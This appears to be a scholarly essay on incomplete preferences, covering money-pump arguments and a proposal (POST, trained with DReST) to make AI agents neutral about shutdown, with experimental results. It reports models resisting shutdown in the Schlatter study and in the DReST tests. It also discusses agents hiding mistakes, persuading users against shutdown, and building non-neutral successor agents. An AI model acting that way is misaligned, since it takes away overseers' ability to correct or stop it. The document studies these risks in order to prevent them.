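Money pumps are easiest to see when preferences form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book by Gustafsson, opens with an academic who prefers a full professorship to an associate professorship, an associate professorship to an assistant professorship because of its prestige, and an assistant professorship to a full professorship because it pays more. A dean charges him $20 each time he swaps his contract for one he prefers. After three swaps, he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

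An agent with incomplete preferences can lose in a similar way. It starts with A and is offered B in exchange. The two are unranked, so it may accept. It is then offered A- in exchange for B. These are also unranked, so it may accept again. It now has A- when it could have kept A, which is better at every permissible weight. Broome's two-day story, in which the student passes up the safe route and then takes the risky one, has the same structure.

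But this agent doesn't have to accept either trade. If it decides each one by tossing a coin, it ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A- a quarter of the time. Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might end up only trading B for A. He calls such a pump non-forcing. To show that rationality requires completeness, he looks for a pump that leaves the agent no choice.

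### Gustafsson's four offers

In his forcing pump, an agent that holds A gets up to four offers, and the pump ends as soon as the agent accepts one. In the version below, A-- is slightly worse than A-, and B- is slightly worse than B. The agent prefers the better version of each option but can't rank any version of A against any version of B. It knows the whole series of offers in advance, so it can work backwards from the last one.

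| Offer | In exchange for A | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B- | Either accept or keep A, because they are unranked |
| Third | B | Accept, because declining might lead to B-, which is worse than B, and could only otherwise lead to A, which is no better |
| Second | A-- | Either accept or decline, because declining leads to B, which is unranked against A-- |
| First | A- | Accept, because declining might lead to A--, which is worse than A-, and could only otherwise lead to B, which is no better |

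The agent therefore accepts the first offer and ends up with A-, although it could have kept A by declining all four.

The argument depends on a rule of caution, used at the first and third offers, that the agent should avoid a path that might lead to something worse than what it can have now and can't lead to anything better. Gustafsson supports the rule by returning to the example of trading A for B and then B for A-. Making both trades is irrational, he argues, so at least one of them must be a mistake. It can't be the second, because A is no longer available by then and the agent has no preference between B and A-, so it must be the first. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does afterwards, so the first trade is a mistake even if the agent would have refused the second.

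The step that permits the second trade relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still ahead. Gustafsson compares the lost chance to keep A to a sunk cost. The principle is reasonable for most decisions, but here it makes the agent distrust its own later choices, and the exploiter uses that distrust. An agent that could trust itself to decline all four offers would have no reason to pay to avoid them.

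### Remembering what one turned down

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, but many writers on AI safety make a related claim about what advanced systems will be like. They argue that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. They usually attribute this claim to "coherence theorems". They then argue that a sufficiently advanced agent won't pursue dominated strategies, so it will maximise expected utility.

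The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that there are no such theorems. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show how an agent can accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, constrain the agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Stephen Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

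Money pumps could still support the claim, but they are arguments with substantive premises, not theorems. Thornley rejects a premise of the pump for completeness by giving the agent a policy of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped A for B will refuse to swap B for A-, because it considers A- worse than A, which it turned down. The refusal doesn't go against its preferences, since it has no preference between B and A-.

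The policy also protects the agent against the four offers. An agent that reaches the second offer has turned down A-, so it won't accept A--. If it reaches the fourth, it has turned down B, so it won't accept B-, and it keeps A. Declining the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B. Since A is better than A- and B is no worse than A-, the agent should now decline it even under Gustafsson's rule of caution.

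Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its later choices. Such an agent turns down an option only if at least one thing it could get later is no worse than that option. Suppose the policy then rules out one later option and leaves another that is worse still. By transitivity, both would be worse than the option the agent turned down, so the agent wouldn't have turned it down.

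Gustafsson would object that the policy violates decision-tree separability, because it lets an option that is no longer available affect the present choice. He also argues that agents who avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan face other problems. But even if he is right about rationality, a designer can build an agent that keeps a record of the options it has declined, which would protect it from money pumps. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against cyclic preferences.

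The record has to last from one trade to the next. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh could swap A for B in one conversation and B for A- in the next, without knowing that it had ever held A. An agent with a single utility function doesn't need a record, because it can decide each trade by comparing the utilities of the two options.

### What Petersen proves

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops the reply into formal results. Under his choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any of them that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. Before the two trades, the agent rules out swapping A for B and then B for A-, because that plan is worse than keeping A. When it later has to choose between B and A-, it remembers this and keeps B.

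Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should make plans, so Petersen considers several methods separately. A naive agent chooses the best plan currently available and reconsiders at every step. A sophisticated agent first predicts what it will choose later. A resolute agent picks a plan and keeps to it, even if a later step goes against its preferences at the time.

| Result | What the agent needs | Status |
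|---|---|---|
| Its preferences never force it into a loss | No preference cycles; it can be short-sighted | Proved for choices with certain results |
| A naive agent never follows a plan that is worse than another available one | Foresight, and a memory of which plans it has excluded | Proved, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| A sophisticated agent never does so either | Foresight, including about its own choices, and the same memory | Proved, even without that condition |
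| A resolute agent never does so either | Foresight and resolve | Follows from the definition of resolute choice |

The first result doesn't contradict Gustafsson's pump, because a short-sighted agent doesn't apply his rule of caution. It would refuse to trade A for A-. Petersen also shows that an agent with sophisticated planning but without the memory built into his rule can still end up with something worse than it could have had.

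Critics worry that an agent with such a memory will gradually come to act as though its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. Suppose an agent chooses B over A+ and then receives an unexpected offer to swap B for A. Because it turned down A+, it has to refuse A, so it now acts as though it preferred B to A. Petersen proves that this can't happen if no new options appear. When new ones appear, he limits the effect by sorting the options into classes, so that two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class. The agent always remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

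This limit doesn't apply to most hard choices. In the numerical example, A and B aren't comparable with each other, but an option that scores 13 on the first value and 3 on the second is comparable with both, so the options don't fall into separate classes. Hard choices usually have this structure, because a large enough improvement to one option makes it better than the other. The limit is more relevant when designers want options to stay incomparable however much one of them improves, as Thornley does for trajectories of different lengths.

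In a comment on Petersen's post, the computer scientist John Wentworth objects that all the trammelling may happen at the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it will act as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan, and might resist attempts to change it. Petersen replies that an agent offered A, A+ and B may choose B today and A+ tomorrow, so its first choice doesn't show that it ranks B above A+. Both points seem correct. The agent had no preference between the plans when it chose, but a designer who wants it to stay neutral while it carries out the plan needs a further guarantee.

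### Pressure towards completeness

Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences in the post *Why Subagents?*, where he argued that a market of traders who each maximise utility can be impossible to exploit even though the market as a whole maximises no utility function. The market accepts a trade only if every trader gains, so it never swaps A for B and never ends up with A-. But it also misses improvements, because if it is offered B for A and then A+ for B, it refuses both trades and keeps A.

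Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, conclude that this missed improvement gives such a system a reason to complete its preferences. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it for another, and either friend can veto a trade.

| Topping | Utility for David | Utility for John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
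| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy therefore have the structure of A, A+ and B. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

David and John can do better by signing a contract in which each gives up one veto. Suppose half the time they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The contract raises David's expected utility from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2, because it leaves the chance of anchovy at one half and replaces mushroom with pepperoni.

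If the second situation is three times as common as the first, giving up both vetoes would hurt David, because the pair would get anchovy too rarely. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. David could give up his veto with probability one third, which would keep the chance of anchovy at three quarters. His expected utility would then rise from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

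Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract of this kind is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They conclude that a system which avoids dominated strategies will end up maximising utility. They say their argument is not fully rigorous, and that it is odd for the system to look ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. They think this could still be realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process set the system's preferences in advance.

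Thornley replies that the argument works only against agents that refuse every unranked trade. An agent that knows both trades are coming can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't know this won't realize that it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change itself. Wentworth answers that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will get, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the real world. Thornley responds that such an agent can estimate the probability of each offer and treat a trade as a lottery.

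Completing the preferences doesn't always help, either. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B, and there are two equally likely possibilities. In the first, choosing B leads to an offer of A+. In the second, choosing A leads to an offer of an improved B. The agent misses an improvement half the time whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or tosses a coin. A fixed choice helps only when one possibility is more likely than the other. If the first has a 60% chance, an agent that always chooses B misses an improvement 40% of the time, while an agent that knew which offer was coming would never miss one.

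Thornley seems to have the stronger argument about what an agent would do to itself, as long as the agent has a good enough model of its future. Training pressure is harder to dismiss, because training can reward complete preferences without the agent ever noticing what it missed. Thornley acknowledges that training may be an obstacle, and that an agent with a preference gap between A and B may have no reason to preserve the gap, since acquiring a preference for A wouldn't lead it to do anything it now considers worse. An agent could therefore avoid every money pump and still lose its preference gaps.

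### Whether a complete agent would do as well

These rules protect an agent with incomplete preferences from losses that an agent using a single permissible weight avoids without having to remember what it declined. Having complete preferences doesn't require an agent to store a ranking of every possible pair of options. Gustafsson compares an agent with complete preferences to a calculator, which has a method for adding any two numbers but doesn't store all the sums.

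This objection is hard to answer for a designer who only wants to avoid losses. Thornley and Petersen show that an agent with incomplete preferences needn't perform worse than one with a well-chosen complete ranking, at least if it has enough foresight and memory, but neither shows that it would perform better.

A designer needs some other reason to want gaps in an agent's preferences. When the person it works for is content with either B or A+, an agent that leaves the two unranked has no motive to give something up to swap one for the other, unlike an agent that compares them using a fixed weight. If this neutrality is worth having, a designer may reasonably accept the extra complexity, provided that training can produce the gaps and keep them.

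## Training gaps in preference so that an agent accepts shutdown

The most developed use of incomplete preferences in alignment is a proposal for keeping AI agents from resisting shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) says that designers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero wouldn't resist, because it doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them. An agent that understands the wider world and can act in it might know this and be able to stop them. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so almost any goal gives such an agent a reason to resist shutdown.

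### Three theorems about the button

Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it interferes to prevent a press and 90% if it interferes to cause one. He proves three theorems about such agents, which amount roughly to this:

1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
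2. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will pay more.

We would expect an agent with a preference to act on it, because interfering with the button makes the preferred outcome more likely. But the theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind the interference itself.

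The claim about discriminating agents is where completeness matters. Suppose an agent collects coins until it is shut down.

1. It is indifferent between a short run with 3 coins and a long run with 5.
2. To be any use at collecting coins, it must prefer a short run with 4 coins to a short run with 3.
3. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it then prefers the short run with 4 coins to the long run with 5, so it has a reason to get the button pressed.
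4. If the extra coin is in the long run instead, it has a reason to prevent a press.

The agent is therefore neutral about shutdown only when the two runs tie exactly, which will be rare.

The more an agent values future rewards, the more reward it will give up now to avoid shutdown. Suppose staying on is worth 10 more than being shut down at the next step, and interfering makes the shutdown button 40 percentage points less likely to be pressed, for an expected gain of 4. An agent that values rewards at the next step 90% as much as rewards now will give up to 3.6 to interfere, while one that values them 50% as much will give up to 2. An agent that ignored later rewards would give up nothing, but it couldn't do any job that required planning.

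Thornley uses the theorems to look for a solution. An agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions, and he chooses to give up completeness.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, ending when it shuts down. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it would prefer 4 coins to 3 in a short trajectory and 6 to 5 in a long one, but have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one.

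"Preference" here describes behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Random choice could reflect either indifference or a gap in preference, and the small-improvement test distinguishes them. Unlike the gap in most hard choices, this gap remains even after large improvements to one option. The agent won't prefer a short run to a long one, however many coins the short run gains.

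Designers would create this gap purely for safety, not to reflect a conflict between human values. Someone who wants a report written would readily choose an agent that finishes it over one that shuts down after the first paragraph. If the designers succeed, they will have shown that training can produce incomplete preferences, but not that it can reproduce the gaps in people's preferences.

The proposal is meant as a backup in case an agent can't be trained to do what people want, or at least to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by satisfying its user isn't resisting, but one that avoids it by manipulating her is. Trajectory length is much easier to observe and reward. Thornley argues that an agent with POST would accept shutdown even if it had learned to want nothing but paperclips. And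 since the agent can stick to a plan, money pumps give it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

### How the agent comes to ignore the odds of shutdown

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent that chooses at random between a short life and a long one would not necessarily resist shutdown half the time, because a deployed agent never gets to choose a length outright. Whatever it does, it might be shut down early or late, so its options are lotteries over lengths. The following example comes from a later experiment, in which an agent could write a script that would probably delay its shutdown, though its work would suffer somewhat.

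| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will write the script. Thornley wants an agent that compares scores only at the same length, 3 with 1 and 9 with 7. This agent finds that the script lowers the score at either length, so it does not interfere with shutdown.

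1. By POST, the agent has no preference between early and late trajectories.
2. Given three further conditions, it has preferences between lotteries only when they give some chance to exactly the same lengths. Both actions in the table allow early and late shutdown, so the agent can prefer one of them.
3. Given other conditions, it satisfies Neutrality. When one such lottery is at least as good at every length and better at one, it always chooses that lottery, whatever the odds of each length.
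4. A stronger result, Neutrality+, covers cases where one action is better at one length and worse at another. The agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the lengths, much as you might act if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment.

The extra conditions matter because POST is also compatible with a set of two utility functions, one that adds 100 points to every late trajectory and one that adds 100 to every early trajectory. The two functions rank writing the script differently, so an agent that preferred an option only when both ranked it higher would have no preference and might write the script. To rule this out, we need the further condition that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. That seems sensible, and Thornley expects competent agents to behave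 this way, but a developer would have to check that a trained agent does.

### A reward that falls with repetition

The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent does the same task several times, and it can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In the coin-collecting version, a coin of value c in episode i earns a reward of:

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

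Here N is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward falls each time the agent repeats a length.

Suppose there are two episodes and two lengths, λ is 0.5, and the agent always collects everything available at the length it chooses, so c/m is 1.

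| Lengths chosen | Reward in episode 1 | Reward in episode 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same length twice | 1 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| One of each | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

An agent with memory could alternate and always earn 2.41. An agent without memory has to use the same probabilities in both episodes. It earns 1.71 if it always chooses the long run. On average, it earns 1.83 if it chooses the long run 90% of the time and 2.06 if it splits evenly, which is the best it can do. It also has to do the task well, since collecting half the available coins would halve its reward. Dividing by m stops the long run from giving a higher reward just because it offers more coins.

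Thornley and colleagues prove that, over two or more episodes, any policy that maximises this reward chooses evenly among the lengths and collects as much as possible at each. They don't want an agent that always chooses the short run, because it would prefer early shutdown, and a more capable agent with that preference might misbehave to get shut down.

### Tests in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first tried the reward on simple agents that move around a grid collecting coins. Entering one cell presses a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, the agent has four moves and the best coin it can reach is worth 2, but if it presses the button, it has eight moves and can reach a coin worth 3.

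They measure usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose, and neutrality as the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, the entropy is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and didn't need many more episodes than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

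Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to agents controlled by neural networks. They trained the agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them in grids that weren't used in training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0 | 0.67 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0 | 0.64 |
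| A2C | DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The higher usefulness surprised the researchers. The agents with the ordinary reward had done better in the training grids, so the researchers suggest that choosing lengths at random keeps an agent from fitting those grids too closely. This is plausible and would be a welcome side effect. But the measure of usefulness ignores any coins the agent misses by choosing the short run.

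### Tests on language models

The April 2026 version of the paper also reported that a fine-tuned language model had reached maximum usefulness and near-maximum neutrality. On 7 October 2026, Cullen and colleagues announced that the order of the options partly explained some of their language-model results. A model that favors options in a certain position can seem to choose at random when the order varies. The team reran the experiments with larger models, random option orders and brief reasoning before each answer. The new figures, used here, replace the earlier ones.

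The researchers fine-tuned four models on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt described a task with a score from 0 to 10, and usually let the model choose when it would be shut down and how well it would do the work. In one prompt, the model could be shut down after 50,000 timesteps and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or be shut down after 100,000 timesteps and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. DReST trains the model to choose the 5 and the 9 equally often. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies of the models with a reward based only on the score.

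On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality, while the comparison models scored at most 0.06. The researchers estimated neutrality from eight answers per prompt, so even a model that chose between the options with equal probability would have averaged only about 0.90. Usefulness was at least 0.99. Most of the randomness remained when the researchers compared only answers given with the options in the same order, so order effects don't explain these results.

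In a harder test, the models faced choices like the one about the script, where delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. The training prompts contained no gambles of this kind. The table shows how often each model chose to delay shutdown. In the low-gain version, delaying shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reward | DReST | Low gain, ordinary reward | Low gain, DReST |
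|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 81% | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99% | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81% | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 93% | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST made every model less willing to pay, as Thornley's theory predicts. But an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never pay, and these models still paid in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test. They learned to choose randomly between stated lengths, but this only partly carried over to gambles, the kind of choice a deployed agent would face.

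There is fairly good evidence that DReST did more than make the models erratic. Noise would pull their choices towards 50%, but two of the models fell below 50% on the low-gain test. The models also nearly always influenced shutdown when this improved the score at some length and lowered it at none, and rarely did so when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. The evidence is weaker for Gemma and GPT-OSS, which stayed above 70% on the low-gain test. A replication would be useful, because the researchers designed that test after noticing that DReST had its largest effect where the gain was small.

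We can't yet infer much about powerful agents from these results. The models only wrote down a decision, and the prompts stated the odds and costs. A deployed agent would have to work out for itself that, for example, hiding a mistake from its supervisor makes shutdown less likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents and environments are simple and that robust POST might be as hard to instil as alignment itself. Thornley guesses that it will be easier, because the condition is simple and trajectory length is easy to reward accurately. They plan to test this.

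### Resistance as a side effect

Even perfect neutrality might not be enough. Commenters on an earlier version of the proposal, *The shutdown problem: incomplete preferences as a solution*, point out that agents may avoid shutdown as a side effect of deceiving people. Neutrality only prevents an agent from accepting a lower score to change the odds of shutdown. If hiding its mistakes would raise its score however long it runs, a neutral agent will hide them, and people will then be slower to shut it down.

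The commenters also worry that such an agent could behave strangely because it has to condition on very unlikely events. To evaluate an outrageous action, it must estimate how well the action would turn out if nobody shut the agent down for a long time, even though people almost certainly would.

POST also doesn't stop an agent from building other agents that resist shutdown, if doing so would help it at every trajectory length. Exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too. Building a non-neutral agent would probably take a separate training process, and a neutral agent wouldn't use extra resources to keep that process secret, which makes the danger easier to catch but doesn't remove it.

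### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the theorems leave out the important fact that people can ask an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes would prefer not to interfere with the button after a request, so it would violate one of Thornley's assumptions.

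Thorstad is also unimpressed by the experimental evidence that models resist shutdown. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept going between 88% and 95% of the time. Asking them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4, which still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may come from unclear instructions, and that none of it shows what a model would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

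These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as evidence that catastrophic resistance is likely. They weaken the case for POST less, because POST is meant to help if an agent turns out not to care about requests. A designer only has to think this possible enough to be worth guarding against, so the case for POST depends on how large its drawbacks are.

Thorstad thinks an agent that is neutral between run lengths gives up too much reward. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 3, an agent that always presses the delay button collects 3, while a perfectly neutral agent, which presses it half the time, averages 2.5. If the coin in the long run were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. If there were ten possible run lengths and only the longest had coins, it would collect on average a tenth of what it could.

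No direct reply seems to have appeared, but Thornley's papers contain part of an answer. Deployed agents choose between lotteries, so they wouldn't decide at random how long to work, and they can still prefer to finish a task sooner. But neutrality still makes them less useful in some cases. In the script example, the neutral agent gives up 0.4 points of expected score. A neutral warehouse robot might not spend a minute recharging if the only benefit were a longer working day. Its designers could make recharging part of the job, so that it improved the robot's score for every length of working day, but they would have to anticipate each case like this. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet measured how useful neutral agents are overall, so the size of the loss is unknown.

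### Giving the shutdown instruction strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues instead propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority over the agent's task, which requires no preference gap between short and long trajectories. They arrive at this by asking how large a bonus the agent should get for obeying.

1. The bonus has to depend on the instruction. Shutting down should earn it if the person asked for a shutdown, and staying on should earn it if she didn't. A bonus for only one of these would make the agent always seek shutdown or always avoid it.
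2. A finite bonus can be too small. If it is worth 10 and ignoring the instruction would let the agent finish a task worth 6, the agent obeys. With two such tasks it would gain 12, so it disobeys. No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks.
3. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, and the agent couldn't tell good work from bad.
4. Strict priority avoids both problems, because the agent scores obedience and the task separately and never adds them up.

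An agent of this kind can have complete preferences. Thornley's conclusion doesn't apply to it because it cares about the instruction itself. Thorstad expects a well-designed agent to behave much like this. Shutdown instructions are also well suited to strict priority because they are relatively clear and the agent can fully obey them.

In their model, though, the agent cannot influence whether the user gives the shutdown instruction. If it could talk her out of wanting a shutdown, it would be obedient whether or not she gave the instruction, so it would choose based on its task. It would then usually try to persuade her, because most tasks go better without a shutdown. POST is designed for this case, at least when persuasion takes resources. Giving obedience strict priority over the task has the advantage that the agent can otherwise plan for a long future, which avoids the losses that worry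 Thorstad.

Training an agent to give shutdown requests top priority may be hard. If the preference data don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the agent will learn whichever choice was more common. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the priority and learning only the value of tasks, but they leave the implementation to future work. Telling a model that an instruction has priority may not be enough. They cite Schlatter and colleagues' finding that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. DReST has produced only partial neutrality in small models, but it is a training method that researchers can already test.

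## Recognising a hard choice and deciding who settles it

DReST puts gaps in an agent's preferences for safety, regardless of what people value. If an assistant's gaps are instead supposed to match people's hard choices, it must first detect which pairs of options are incomparable. Someone or something must then settle the choice so that the assistant can act.

### An ensemble that ranks options only when its members agree

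Hájek and Rabinowicz compare a person's permissible orderings to a jury in her head, where each juror ranks the options differently. Wang uses this idea to design an agent that detects hard choices. The agent contains several reward models that weight the same objectives slightly differently. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, it is indifferent. If they disagree, it treats the choice as hard.

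Three models, with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first value, are enough to try this on the numerical example.

| Weight on the first value | A+ or A | A or B | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A+, 5.6 to 5.4 | B, 6.6 to 5.4 | B, 6.6 to 5.6 |
| 0.5 | A+, 6.25 to 6 | Tie at 6 | A+, 6.25 to 6 |
| 0.6 | A+, 6.9 to 6.6 | A, 6.6 to 5.4 | A+, 6.9 to 5.4 |
| Ensemble's verdict | A+ is better | Hard choice | Hard choice |

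The ensemble ranks A+ above A but can't rank either against B, which is the pattern the small-improvement test looks for.

Engineers already use ensembles, but they usually average the members' scores or go with the majority. Either method would rank A+ above B, because A+ has the higher average (6.25 to 6) and scores higher on two of the three members. Robust optimisation, which compares options by their worst case over a range of weights, would also rank A+ first, since its lowest total is 5.6 and B's is 5.4. Of these methods, only requiring all three members to agree leaves the pair unranked.

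Wang adds that robust optimisation assumes there is a correct weight that nobody knows, while the ensemble assumes there isn't one. The same three models could serve either purpose, but their disagreement would call for different responses. If the correct weight is unknown, the agent should look for evidence that narrows the range, but if all the weights are permissible, no evidence will narrow it and someone has to choose. The ensemble's members must therefore differ because they represent different permissible weights. Reward models that start training from different random settings may disagree about A and B merely because of noise.

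Unanimity also flags some trivial choices as hard. An option that scores 8.99 and 3.01 is unranked against A, although the two differ by only a hundredth of a point on each value. The agent could identify such cases by checking how large an improvement would make its members agree. Raising A's first score by just over 0.005 would make them all prefer A to this option, but A needs more than 3 extra points to beat B at every weight.

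A simpler detector would flag a choice as hard whenever a model's answers have high entropy, meaning they are split almost evenly. Wang rejects this method because a tie or doubt can also produce an even split. The method can also miss hard choices. Suppose a developer trains a model with a single weight of 0.5 and a weak penalty for changing its behaviour (a β of 0.05 in the earlier formula). If A+ and B were equally likely before training, the trained model will choose A+ about 99% of the time, so its entropy will be close to zero.

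Wang hasn't tested the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. The members at 0.4 and 0.6 are enough for comparing pairs. A car's planner with five penalties, each with a lowest and highest permissible weight, might need up to 32 members to cover every combination.

The ensemble does reduce the amount of training data needed. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, worry that a robot would need training data about pairs of items, because parity isn't transitive and can't be read off a single score for each item. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs. But an ensemble can calculate which pairs are unranked from each item's scores on the separate values and the range of weights.

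### Who fixes the range of weights

Using the ensemble means deciding where a range of weights ends instead of choosing a single weight. In the table, an option's second score stays at 3 while its first score varies.

| Permissible weights | First scores that leave the option unranked against B | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.51 | About 8.8 to 9.2 | A+ is better |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 7 to 12 | Hard choice |
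| 0.2 to 0.8 | 4.5 to 27 | Hard choice |

An engineer who wanted the system to interrupt people less often could narrow the range, and users would see only that it had become more decisive. Wang says the weights should reflect the permissible trade-offs but doesn't explain how to find them.

A personal assistant could get the range of weights from its user through ordinary comparisons. It would ask her to choose between A and B, raising A's first score until she clearly preferred A, then lowering it until she clearly preferred B. If her preference became clear at 12 and 7, the range would be 0.4 to 0.6. This assumes that she judges by a weighted sum. An epistemicist would say that the range measures only her ignorance. When a system affects many people, they may also disagree about the range.

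*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are values too, so they can conflict in the same way. On this argument, designers who try to settle such questions with a higher-level rule must either stop at an arbitrary level or keep adding rules forever. Stopping arbitrarily is less damaging for a range than for a single weight, because a slightly wrong range misclassifies only the pairs near its edges.

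### What it costs to end a hard choice

Once the agent has discarded every option that all its members rank below another, it still has to choose between A+ and B. Spizzirri argues that keeping objectives separate only postpones this problem. To act, the agent must either weight the values, which treats them as if they had a common measure, choose arbitrarily, which gives up the claim to be aligned, or ask a person every time, which doesn't scale. Wang considers another possibility, in which the agent revises its own objectives until it has a preference.

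How much these drawbacks matter depends on the case. Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that must balance free expression against users' safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. People who write similar posts can reasonably expect similar treatment, and a fixed weighting provides it. If a weight of 0.5 is permissible, a platform can adopt it for consistency without claiming it is the only correct one, even though Spizzirri calls such weights arbitrary. The platform should then tell users that another rule would also have been reasonable.

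Picking at random is quick and takes little effort, and Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona. If the agent has already removed the worse options, tossing a coin does not abandon alignment, although Spizzirri suggests it does. Tossing a coin to choose a child's foster home still seems wrong, even when two homes are incomparable, perhaps because the child deserves a reason. An agent that repeatedly picks at random also needs to remember what it turned down to avoid money pumps.

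Referring the choice to a person suits hiring or transplant policy, where people have days or weeks to think, but driving doesn't allow that much time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres a second, so if a passenger took five seconds to look up and understand the question, the car would travel about 70 metres before she answered. Wang concludes that handing every hard choice back to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and create severe hazards, and that the same is probably true of algorithmic trading and some medical and military uses.

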